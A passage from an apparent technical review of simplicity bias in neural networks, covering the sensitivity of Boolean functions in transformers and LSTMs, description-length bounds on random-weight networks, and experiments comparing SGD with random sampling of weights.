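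De Palma and colleagues' formulas can separate the two effects. In a random network with two hidden layers and no bias terms, two unrelated strings get different outputs about 34% of the time, so if imbalance were the only cause of low sensitivity, a single flip would also change the output about 34% of the time. For strings of 100 bits, the formulas give about 6%. Imbalance explains the fall from 50% to 34%, and most of the remaining fall reflects a real tendency to treat similar strings alike. The trained digit networks are not nearly constant on images either, because about half of the digits are even and the networks classify 98.8% of test images correctly.

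### Transformers and LSTMs

Most later work on sensitivity concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer processes a whole sequence of tokens (words, image patches or, here, single bits). In each layer, every position collects a weighted average of information from the others. An LSTM, an older design, processes one token at a time and updates an internal memory.

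In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) measured the sensitivity of transformers and LSTMs with random weights, mostly on strings of 20 bits. When they sampled every weight uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers computed functions of very low sensitivity far more often than LSTMs did. With the smaller starting weights that people use in practice, both had low sensitivity and the gap was narrower. The distributions of sensitivity alone do not show how much of the difference comes from nearly constant outputs.

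Their training experiment is less open to that objection. They gave random labels to 1,000 strings of 40 bits and trained both architectures until each fitted every label. Since about half of the labels were 1, the trained networks could not be nearly constant on these strings. Two random strings differ in about 20 places, so the training data give almost no information about the effect of a single flip. Sensitivity started low in both architectures and rose during training, but it ended lower in the transformers than in the LSTMs.

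Bhattamishra and colleagues then used functions that depend on only a few bits. Transformers learned the parity of 4 bits out of 40 from 30,000 examples, even when 5% to 20% of the labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted the training data perfectly but stayed near 50% accuracy on new strings. When the function was the parity of all 40 bits, only the LSTMs generalized.

This fits a preference for low sensitivity, since the two parities have average sensitivities of 4 and 40. But Bhattamishra and colleagues deny that the preference directly explains the transformers' success on sparse parity. Constant functions are even less sensitive, and the experiment does not show how a transformer finds the right 4 bits. They also report two negative results: transformers and LSTMs did about equally well on variable-length versions of these tasks, and transformers trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews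 did not consistently end with lower sensitivity.

### Why transformers lose sensitive functions

A transformer can compute parity, so the difficulty must be in finding or keeping the right weights. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this difficulty to averaging. When a position averages over n tokens, one bit typically contributes about 1/n of the result. To compute parity, the network must amplify this contribution enough that flipping the bit reverses the output.

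Layer normalization can amplify small differences when the standard deviation of the numbers at a position is close to zero, because it divides those numbers by their standard deviation. But a slight change to the weights moves the standard deviation away from zero, and most of the amplification disappears.

Hahn and Rofin proved a theorem relating average sensitivity to sharpness, the mean squared change in a model's output when all its weights move slightly in a random direction. For a transformer that returns 1 or −1 and is wide enough relative to its depth, the sharpness on very long inputs is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a small term. Parity has average sensitivity n, so the bound is close to 1 however small the change to the weights, about as large an error as replacing every output with 0. The average sensitivity of majority grows only as √n,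 so the bound goes to zero as n grows and places no useful limit on sharpness.

One study trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits to compute the parity, the majority or the first bit. Parity is the most sensitive of these functions, since flipping any bit changes it. The sharpness of the loss around the trained weights rose steadily with string length for parity, while for the other two functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. The study also trained transformers on part of the truth table of random ten-bit functions and used their predictions to fill in the rest. The completed functions had lower sensitivity than the originals, and new transformers trained on the completed tables had lower sharpness than ones trained on the originals.

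The theorem describes the region around a solution, not the path training takes. It therefore explains why training would easily move away from a sensitive function, but does not prove that training never finds one. Transformers in these experiments learned parity of 25 bits in dozens of runs, and sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero.

Letting the transformer write down intermediate results removes the problem. At step i, it predicts the parity of the first i bits, which depends only on the previous answer and the next bit. Each step then has low sensitivity, and sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. This method lowers sensitivity without changing the final answer, but it also gives the network a correct label for every step, which would help regardless of sensitivity.

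*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger form of the objection about constant outputs. Software usually adds a small constant to the variance in layer normalization to avoid dividing by zero. They prove that this constant limits the amplification, so on long enough inputs a transformer cannot separate two classes by any fixed margin. The only functions it can still compute with such a margin are constant, so in this limit low sensitivity means constant output.

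Kövér and colleagues prove that, without the added constant, almost every setting of the weights gives a function with many strings of sensitivity 0 once the inputs are long enough. Parity has no such strings, and neither does the function that returns the first bit, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. Majority has a higher average sensitivity but exponentially many strings of sensitivity 0, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that it occupies a non-negligible share of weight space. Judged by average sensitivity, the first-bit function is therefore simpler than majority, which is the opposite of the order this theory suggests. This conflict does not show up at practical input lengths, where transformers learned both functions reliably.

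Kövér and colleagues argue that the bias is real because 100% of random transformers have at least one string of sensitivity 0 on long inputs, compared with only about 63% of uniformly random functions. The result therefore can't be explained by how common such strings are among all functions, but the transformers could still be computing nearly constant functions, since every string has sensitivity 0 under a constant function.

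### Which changes count as small

Sensitivity treats a single flip as the smallest change. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity has notable drawbacks and proposes noise stability instead, which in the analysis of Boolean functions measures how well an output survives when every bit may flip at once. The choice can reverse a ranking:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Chance that the output changes if each bit flips with probability 10% |
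|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 10% |
| Parity of 3 chosen bits | 3 | 24% |
| Majority of 101 bits | 8.0 | about 20% |

Majority is more than twice as sensitive as the three-bit parity when sensitivity is measured by flipping single bits, but it is the more stable of the two when noise is applied to all the bits. Sensitivity also depends on how the input is encoded. If the input listed the parity of the first bit, the first two bits, and so on, the parity of the whole string would be the last entry and would have a sensitivity of 1.

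Images and text have no obvious equivalent of flipping a bit. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) add a little random noise to one image patch, or to the numbers that represent one token (a word or piece of a word), and check whether the predicted label changes. They repeat this for every patch or token. They chose noise over swapping in a random token because a random token may be nothing like the original, so the test would no longer measure sensitivity to small changes.

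By this measure, transformers were less sensitive than several other architectures on images and less sensitive than LSTMs on text. LSTMs were most sensitive to changes in the most recent tokens, while transformers were about equally sensitive to changes at every position. When Vasudeva and colleagues added noise to the whole input, the gap between architectures was smaller, so transformers' lower sensitivity is partly specific to changes confined to one token.

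They also built a data set to separate low sensitivity from dependence on few tokens. A small transformer could identify the class from one rare, fully reliable kind of token, or from whichever of two groups of common tokens was in the majority. In one version, each example had three copies of the rare token, and the common tokens favoured the right class by 3 to 2. Changing one token could then overturn the majority but not remove all the rare tokens. In the other version, each example had one rare token and a majority of 12 to 5, which made the majority rule less sensitive. The model used the less sensitive rule in both versions, so it relied on few kinds of token only when that lowered sensitivity.

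Signal strength could explain the same choice. In the first version, the average token counts of the two classes differ 12 times as much on the rare tokens as on the common ones. In the second, they differ 1.6 times as much on the common tokens as on the rare ones. A model that learns the strongest signal first would also have picked the less sensitive rule both times.

Vasudeva and colleagues also trained transformers with an added loss term that lowers sensitivity. These transformers were more robust to corrupted images and ended in flatter regions of the loss. This is evidence that lowering sensitivity has useful effects, but it does not show that ordinary training selects functions because they have low sensitivity.

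### Training on inputs with flipped bits

In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the bias by adding errors to the training inputs. They computed each label from the original string, flipped each bit with probability p, and trained a network on the damaged strings with their original labels. They then tested the network on undamaged strings to see whether it had learned the original function.

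Noise in the inputs can change which rule is best. Take the AND of three bits and suppose that each bit flips 25% of the time. If the noisy string is 111, the probability that the original was also 111 is only 0.75³, or 42%. The best prediction is therefore 0 for every string, and a network that minimizes its errors on the noisy data will learn this constant function.

Majority over an odd number of bits and parity are exceptions, because for them the original function remains the best rule on damaged strings. For majorities of 5 bits out of 20, 5 out of 40, and 3 out of 50, Peters and colleagues trained each type of model 300 times at each noise rate, varying the starting weights and settings. At modest noise rates, the median transformer was more accurate than the best LSTM, and its accuracy was close to the highest possible. On the parity of 4 bits out of 20, many transformers and LSTMs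 failed, but among models that did about equally well without noise, only transformers learned the function from damaged strings.

For most other functions, the best rule for strings with flipped bits differs from the original function and is less sensitive. Peters and colleagues derived the size of this effect for random functions of n bits, where n is large. When 20% of the bits are flipped, the average sensitivity falls from 0.50n to 0.34n.

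They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depend on at least five of ten bits. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on damaged strings, with little overfitting, but generally failed to learn the original function. They did worse on undamaged strings when the original function was much more sensitive than the best noisy rule. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that a learner that only minimized its errors would show the same pattern, because when the two rules differ more in sensitivity, they also tend to differ more in accuracy on the damaged data.

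To remove most of this difference in accuracy, they searched for a function whose best noisy rule is less sensitive but hardly more accurate. The one they chose returns 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1, and p is 20%. Working through the probabilities shows how close the two rules are:

| | Original function | Best rule on damaged strings |
|---|---|---|
| Returns 1 when the number of ones is | 3 or 4 | 2, 3 or 4 |
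| Average sensitivity | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy on damaged strings | 62.0% | 62.4% |

With 10,000 training examples, chance alone can produce a difference of this size. Neither rule is close to constant, since the original returns 1 on 49% of strings and the noisy rule returns 1 on 60%. Transformers still moved toward the less sensitive rule. LSTMs instead memorized the damaged training examples, so they also failed to learn the original rule.

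Peters and colleagues then changed the network's sensitivity directly. They estimated it during training and subtracted λ times the estimate from the loss, which penalized low sensitivity. (Their abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity, but the formula has the opposite effect.) With λ near 1, the transformers learned the original function instead of the simpler rule.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation across 3,200 functions, because those functions differed in many ways at once, any of which could have caused the failures. In this experiment, only the pressure on sensitivity changed, while the architecture, data and target stayed the same, so that pressure must have caused the change in outcome.

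The experiment does not fully identify the cause of the original failure. The two rules are almost tied, so even a weak push toward the more sensitive one could change which rule the network learns, regardless of why it failed before. The penalty also worked only for a narrow range of λ. It did not help with the majority of 4 bits out of 30 at p = 32%, where the best noisy rule returns one answer for most strings and is much more accurate on the damaged data than the original function.

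## Short description length in networks with random weights

A one-line program computes parity, so parity is one of the simplest functions by description length, even though it has the highest possible average sensitivity. Several papers argue that random networks favour functions with short descriptions, but whether parity is one of those functions depends on the language used to describe it.

### Kolmogorov complexity and its stand-in

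The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. It can be applied to a function of seven bits by writing the function's truth table as a 128-bit string. Most truth tables have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2¹²⁸ tables but fewer than 2¹¹⁸ programs of up to 117 bits, so less than one table in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the table.

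A string's complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. If an interpreter for language B takes c bits to write in language A, any B program can run in A with the interpreter in front of it, so any string's complexity in A exceeds its complexity in B by at most c. This constant hardly matters for strings of millions of bits, but it can matter more than anything else for a table of 128 bits because, for any given table, one could design a language in which a one-bit program prints it.

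Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. One can run every short program and note which ones print the string, but some will still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish.

Experiments therefore use compression instead. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, adapted a method that Lempel and Ziv published in 1976. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, where each word ends as soon as it is no longer a copy of something earlier. For example, 010101… has three words: 0, 1, and the whole remainder, which repeats the beginning. The complexity is the number of words times log₂ of the string's length, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. Constant strings simply get log₂ of the length. For functions of seven bits, with the inputs in numerical order, the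 formula gives these values:

| Function of seven bits | Words (forwards, backwards) | Lempel-Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | – | 7 |
| AND of all bits | 2, 3 | 17.5 |
| First bit | 3, 3 | 21 |
| Fourth bit | 4, 4 | 28 |
| Parity | 13, 13 | 91 |
| Typical random function | about 20 each | about 140 |

Parity gets a fairly high Lempel-Ziv value because the method detects only repeated stretches, and parity's truth table repeats in a complicated way. The value also depends on the order of the inputs. If the table listed all the inputs with an even number of ones first, parity would become 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, and its complexity would fall from 91 to 21. Sorting by parity is a simple order, so even a simple order can change the Lempel-Ziv value substantially. Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the effect of the order negligible as long as the order is simple, which is reasonable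 for the Kolmogorov complexity of long tables but does not hold for the Lempel-Ziv value in this example.

### Why probable outputs must be simple

The theoretical argument starts with a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips. A particular program of length l comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ. The shortest program that prints x has length K(x), so a universal computer prints x with probability at least 2^(−K(x)). Levin proved in 1974 that this probability is also at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)). For a universal computer, the length of an output's shortest description therefore determines its probability up to a constant factor.

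A neural network is not a universal computer, so Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker result for ordinary maps from inputs to outputs. In the case of the parameter-function map, the inputs are settings of the weights and the outputs are whole functions. Anyone who knows the map can run it on every input, work out the probability of each output, and assign short code words to the common ones. An output with probability P then needs a code word of about 1 − log₂ P bits. For example, a function that comes up once in a thousand draws needs about 11 bits, plus a fixed cost for describing the map. Common outputs therefore always have short descriptions. In practical form, the bound is

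P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where K̃ is an estimate such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a and b depend on the map but not on the output. Dingle and colleagues list five conditions:

- The map takes far fewer bits to describe than a typical output.
- There are many more inputs than outputs.
- There are many outputs.
- The map is nonlinear.
- The map does not mainly produce outputs like the digits of π, which have a short program but look random to a compression method.

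They tested the bound on systems such as RNA folding and a model of financial trading, and it fitted well. They also built a map that breaks the first condition. It multiplies a string of 32 bits by a random 32 × 32 matrix of ones and minus ones and keeps only the signs of the results. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The matrix takes 1,024 bits to describe, which is enough to make arbitrary outputs common. When they used matrices with a simple repeating pattern, the bias toward simple outputs returned.

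Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that the parameter-function map meets the first condition because the description of an architecture grows only slowly with the number of input bits n, while a typical truth table takes 2ⁿ bits. This argument holds for large n, but their main experiment uses only seven input bits. At that size, a program that builds and evaluates a network is probably longer than the 128-bit truth table, so the theory does not strictly apply. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge that the bound works surprisingly well for systems too small for the proof to cover.

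The bound is only an upper limit, so it excludes outputs that are both complex and common but allows simple outputs to be rare, and in practice many are. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) calls the abundance of simple, improbable outputs a signature of this kind of bias, and *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) is about such outputs. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Since most inputs are complex, these outputs have a limited share of the total probability. A randomly drawn input therefore usually gives an output near the bound, even though most possible outputs are far below it.

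A bias toward individual simple functions also doesn't mean that a random network usually computes a simple one. Suppose each extra bit of complexity halves the probability of a function but doubles the number of functions. Every level of complexity then has the same total probability. The value of a determines whether simple or complex functions have more total probability. Mingard's Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), reports that a is about 1 for small initial weights and falls below 1 when their variance is large enough. Complex functions are then more probable in total, because their number grows faster than the probability of each one falls.

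### A hundred million random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the prediction on a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one output bit. They first checked that the network could express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions. Then they drew the weights at random 10⁸ times and counted how often each function came up.

If all functions were equally likely, the sample of 10⁸ draws would almost certainly contain no repeats. The sample has about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, and each pair would match with probability 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸, so the expected number of matches would be about 1.5 × 10⁻²³.

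The same functions often came up more than once. When Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the function at rank r had a probability of roughly 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most common function comes up about 1.1 million times in 10⁸ draws, and the thousandth most common about 1,100 times. Different distributions of the weights gave nearly the same curve.

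All the common functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the highest probability at each complexity level fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased, as the bound predicts. The results were similar when the researchers measured complexity by the size of a small Boolean formula for the function, or by sensitivity.

The plot of probability against complexity leaves out functions that came up only once, because their true probability could be far below one in 10⁸. This is sensible, but it may exclude most of the draws. If the ranking formula held for all 2¹²⁸ functions, those expected at least once in 10⁸ draws would together have only about a sixth of the total probability. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the most common functions are simple, but weaker evidence about what a typical random network computes.

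Valle Pérez and colleagues also sampled random convolutional networks and recorded how each labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Common labellings were again simpler, but here "simpler" meant that fewer images had a nearby input with a different label. This extends the sensitivity result to larger networks, but not necessarily the result on description length.

### How much of the bias is imbalance

A function that almost always returns the same output has a short description even if the exceptions follow no pattern. Specifying six randomly chosen inputs out of 128 takes about 32 bits, plus a few bits for the number six, whereas specifying 64 takes about 124 bits. A preference for such unbalanced functions would therefore look like a preference for short descriptions.

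Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) proved in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* that even the simplest network, a perceptron, has this bias. Their perceptron multiplies each input bit by a weight, adds the products, and returns 1 if the sum is positive. Let t be the number of inputs for which it returns 1. If each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has the same probability.

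With two input bits, one can check this by hand. Suppose the first weight is larger in size than the second:

| Sign of first weight | Sign of second weight | Inputs with output 1 | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | none | 0 |
| − | + | 01 | 1 |
| + | − | 10, 11 | 2 |
| + | + | 01, 10, 11 | 3 |

The four combinations of signs are equally likely and each gives a different t, so the four values of t are equally likely. Mingard and colleagues proved that each combination of signs gives a different t for any number of bits and almost any weight sizes.

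A uniformly random function of seven bits returns 1 on between 47 and 81 of its 128 inputs more than 99% of the time. A perceptron with random weights does so only 27% of the time. It computes the constant function 0 with probability 1/128, whereas a uniformly random function does so with probability 1/2¹²⁸.

In very wide networks, adding ReLU layers makes the imbalance stronger. As the number of layers grows, the probability of each of the two constant functions approaches one half. Part of the simplicity that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured in their two-layer network is therefore probably just a result of its functions being close to constant.

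To see what else there is, one can compare functions with the same t. For a perceptron with five input bits and uniformly distributed weights, Mingard and colleagues' results give these probabilities:

| Function of five bits | Probability |
|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 1 in 32 |
| Last bit | 1 in 3,840 |
| Average over the balanced functions this perceptron can compute | 1 in 11,840 |

The function that returns the last bit is perfectly balanced and has a very short description. It is about three times as likely as the average balanced function, or about ten times if the weights are Gaussian. The constant function is 370 times as likely as the average balanced function. So a bias toward simple patterns remains when balance is fixed, but it is smaller in this example. Unlike the theorem about t, it also depends on the distribution of the weights.

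Another test removed imbalance by coding the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. With this coding, a perceptron without a threshold always gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so every function it computes is balanced. Some functions were still much more common than others, and the common ones tended to have lower Lempel-Ziv complexity.

Both tests used perceptrons, which can compute only functions with a single flat boundary. For networks with two hidden layers, the corresponding evidence comes from training. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained such networks on perfectly balanced functions, and the networks made more errors on functions with higher Lempel-Ziv complexity.

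### When every available function is simple

The bound would hold for a model that could compute only constant functions and single bits, because all its outputs, including the common ones, would be simple. Such a model could not learn anything else, so satisfying the bound is not in itself evidence of a useful bias.

This objection has some force for perceptrons. With seven input bits and a threshold, they can express at most 2⁴⁹ functions, so 49 bits are enough to identify any one of them once the architecture is known. The objection is much weaker for the larger network of Valle Pérez and colleagues, which can express almost every function. Mingard and colleagues proved that one hidden layer of 64 units is enough to compute every function of seven bits. Networks like these can express complex functions, but random weights rarely produce any particular one.

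The reply is incomplete, however, because the bound does not give a lower limit on the probability of each simple function. One would want such a limit to explain why networks learn so many different useful functions.

### Short programs that networks cannot express cheaply

A short program can run for a very long time, because a loop takes only a few symbols to write however often it repeats. An ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of steps and has separate weights for each. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* points out that a function can have a small program without having a small circuit.

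Repetition across the input causes the same problem. "Copy every bit to the output" is a very short program, but a fully connected network has to learn the copying separately for each position. If all the training inputs are odd numbers, the last bit is always 1, and learning to copy the other bits doesn't help the network copy a 0 there. Recognizing palindromes also takes only a short program but is awkward for such a network.

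Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, describes the problem as a translation between languages that may work in only one direction. Bushnaq defines the cost of a function in a network as −log₂ of the share of weight settings that compute it to within a chosen tolerance. A function that takes up a millionth of weight space costs about 20 bits. Bushnaq then considers two conjectures:

- **From network to program:** a function that is cheap in the network also has a short program, apart from the fixed cost of describing the network. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network.
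- **From program to network:** a function with a short program is also cheap in the network. Bushnaq thinks this is false for networks in general, because many architectures cannot simulate a computer.

The usual argument that the choice of language changes description length by at most a constant requires an interpreter for each language written in the other. Recurrent networks, and transformers that write out intermediate steps, can simulate a computer with limited time and memory. But Bushnaq was unable to prove the second conjecture even for such transformers.

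Some authors compare neural networks with Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) explains why no practical method can learn every computable pattern. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. The same holds for any neural network, so a bias toward short programs can apply to some kinds of program at most.

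### Volume in weight space and program length

In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet (2024) objects that the share of weight space around a solution does not measure program length. The usual link between the two holds for "regular" statistical models, in which each parameter has a distinct effect on the predictions. Neural networks are not regular, because many different weight settings compute the same function.

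Murfet's example is a computer that sometimes misreads a symbol of its own program. The misreading rates act as adjustable parameters. Suppose one program gives a wrong output whenever it misreads a certain symbol, so a misreading rate of 1% makes about 1% of its outputs wrong. Another program of the same length can recover from one misreading but not two, so at the same rate only about 0.01% of its outputs are wrong. If at most 0.01% of outputs may be wrong, the misreading rate can be as high as about 0.01% for the first program and about 1% for the second. The range of acceptable rates is therefore about 100 times as wide for the second program, although the two programs are equally long.

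A learner biased towards large volumes would thus tend to select the program that corrects errors. Murfet notes that nobody knows whether neural network training has this bias. The example still shows that programs of equal length can have different volumes.

Bushnaq's definition is a partial reply because it converts volume into a code length. A Bayesian learner that starts by treating all weight settings as equally likely will predict nearly as well as any function the network can compute. Its extra error over all the data, measured in bits, is at most the function's code length in the network plus a small allowance for the tolerance. This code length plays the same role in the bound as program length does in Solomonoff induction.

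The disagreement is partly about whether to count only the shortest description or all of them. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* argues that having many descriptions is another way to be simple, and a better measure would count them all. For a universal computer the choice hardly matters, because by Levin's theorem the two measures differ by at most a constant, but no such theorem covers networks. Volume is a legitimate code length in the network's own language, but results about it do not automatically hold in other languages.

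### A network whose language is logic

Mingard's thesis identifies the language exactly for one type of network. It has a single hidden layer, and each first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. A weight of 1 means an input bit must be 1, a weight of −1 means it must be 0, and a weight of 0 means it doesn't matter. Each unit also adds a fixed constant so that it outputs 1 only when all its conditions hold. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 only if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. The output layer returns 1 if any of these units is active, and a final switch can reverse the answer.

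Such a network is a logical formula in disjunctive normal form, which joins several AND terms with OR. Mingard proved that the networks and the formulas correspond one to one, apart from the order of the hidden units. The number of nonzero first-layer weights equals the number of conditions in the formula, so among the networks that compute a given function, the one with the fewest such weights gives the shortest formula.

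Parity of seven bits has a very long description in this language. A term that left out one of the bits would accept two strings that differ only in that bit, but these always have opposite parity. Every term must therefore specify all seven bits, and so accepts just one string. Since 64 strings have an odd number of ones, the formula needs 64 terms and 448 conditions.

| Function of seven bits | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Conditions in the shortest formula |
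|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7 | 0 |
| AND of all bits | 17.5 | 7 |
| First bit | 21 | 1 |
| Parity | 91 | 448 |
| Typical random function | about 140 | fewer than 448 |

No function of seven bits needs a longer formula than parity, so a random truth table is simpler than parity in this language, although its Lempel-Ziv complexity is higher. The two measures also rank AND and the first bit differently. If the language had a symbol for "exactly one of these two is true", a formula for parity would use each bit only once.

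Mingard drew random weights for such a network with four input bits 10⁸ times. The draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 possible functions, and functions with short formulas were generally far more common. But parity functions were much rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length, so formula length does not fully determine a function's probability, even in the network's own language.

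One can calculate the probability of parity exactly for seven input bits and 64 hidden units, the fewest that can express every function. Each hidden unit must hold a different one of the 64 terms. The terms can be arranged in 64! ways, out of 3⁴⁴⁸ settings of the first-layer weights, so the probability is about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁵. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Parity is therefore about 10⁸⁶ times less likely than the average function, even though a one-line program can compute it.

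This number does not apply to ordinary ReLU networks. Their weights can take any value, so a hidden unit can add up all the bits, and seven such units are enough to compute parity as a zigzag function of the sum.

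## Whether trained networks keep the bias toward short descriptions

Nobody deploys a network with random weights, so the experiments on random weights matter in practice only if training preserves the bias they found. The usual argument that it does has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network with random weights is more likely to compute a given function if the function has a short description.
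2. Training picks among the functions that fit the training data roughly in proportion to these probabilities.
3. Trained networks therefore compute functions with short descriptions.

The premise about training is that it ends at a fitting function f with probability of about P(f)/P(S), where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, and P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit the training set S. If so, the training data rule out some functions but do not change the relative odds of the rest. For example, if random weights compute one fitting function once in a thousand draws and another once in a million, training should find the first 1,000 times as often.

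Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also requires that the far more numerous complex functions do not outweigh the simple ones in total.

### Comparing SGD with random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, directly tested the premise about training. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights, stopped each run when the network first classified every training image correctly, and recorded its labels for the same 100 test images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if all 100 labels matched, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

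The comparison requires random networks that also fit the 10,000 training images, and nobody could find one by sampling weights at random. Mingard and colleagues used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. When the weights of such a network are random, its outputs on any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, so one can fix the outputs on the training images and sample the outputs on the test images.

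The SGD runs and the random samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the runs and 99.96% of the samples. A function's probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, even though the average function has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. The neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent with tiny steps in very wide networks, matched SGD less closely, as the functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

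The agreement is less surprising than it may seem given 10³⁰ possible labellings. Only about 167,000 of them have three errors or fewer, and any two accurate classifiers will both produce labellings from that small set. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so they could estimate a function's probability by multiplying the error rates for individual images. The match across 913 functions therefore mostly shows that SGD and random sampling tend to produce errors on the same images.

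They found similar correlations for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of SGD. Adding a pooling layer to a convolutional network made the most probable function with a single error more common under both random sampling and training with Adam. This is useful evidence because changing the architecture shifted both distributions in the same direction.

However, the image experiments provide little evidence about description length, because they used the same sensitivity-based measure of complexity as Valle Pérez and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. They support the premise that training follows the prior, but they do not show which kind of simplicity trained networks inherit from it.

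### Guessing weights until they fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, trained networks without gradients. Their "guess and check" method draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training set, and repeats until a network fits. This samples from the prior over functions exactly as the premise describes, but it is feasible only for tiny training sets. Guessing 32 binary labels by coin toss would succeed about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

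In the slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang describes networks with more than 10,000 weights, trained on 2 to 32 examples to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Guess and check reached about the same test accuracy as SGD. The networks were large enough that some weight settings fitted every training example but misclassified all 10,000 test images.

The result depends on Chiang and colleagues' choice to compare only networks with similar training loss, which they calculated after rescaling the weights in each layer. Without this matching, SGD would have done much better than guessing, because most of the guessed networks classified the training examples correctly but had a higher loss. So SGD chooses in proportion to the prior at most among networks that fit with a similar loss, not among all networks that fit.

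For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used search methods that change one weight at a time or try random points near the best solution so far. The resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained with SGD, which suggests that gradients are not essential for generalization. But these searches do not sample from the prior either, and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment does not directly support their hypothesis.

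Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) and got a different result. They argued that confounding factors had affected the earlier experiments. They found that guess and check generalized worse than SGD, and that making networks wider helped SGD but not guess and check.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that such a gap exists when a product of weight matrices has to recover a low-rank matrix. Gradient descent from small weights does well on this task, but as the matrices become wider, guess and check ends up no better than a single random draw that ignores the data.

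The simplest case, a product of two matrices, shows why. Each entry of the product is a sum over all the hidden units. With many hidden units, the entries behave like independent normal variables, so the known entries don't help predict the missing ones. The prior then has no bias toward low rank, so the low rank that gradient descent finds must come from training. By contrast, Alexander and colleagues proved that for linear networks whose product is scaled to a fixed size, guess and check improves with depth until it generalizes perfectly.

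A theorem about ReLU networks is more favourable to random sampling. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) consider a large network with W units in each of D layers and weights in a fixed range. They draw its weights uniformly from all the settings that fit n training examples. If a small network with w units in each of d layers closely approximates the target function, then with high probability the large network is noticeably wrong on a fraction of new inputs no greater than about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

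The large network can compute the same function as the small one with an enormous number of different weight settings, because each layer needs only w of its W units. The weights into those w units must be close to particular values, near zero for connections from spare units, but the weights into the spare units can be almost anything. With w = 10 and W = 1,000, only about 1% of the weights are constrained. Functions that a small network can compute therefore take up far more of the weight space than functions that need the whole network.

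This amounts to a bias toward short descriptions in the language of networks, where a description's length depends on the size of the smallest network that computes the function. The bound gets worse as W grows while n stays fixed, so it does not contradict the result of Alexander and colleagues on very wide networks. The theorem also applies only to random sampling, so it does not show that SGD behaves the same way. Madhow and Wang chose random sampling to find out how much generalization is possible without help from the optimizer.

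### Changing the prior

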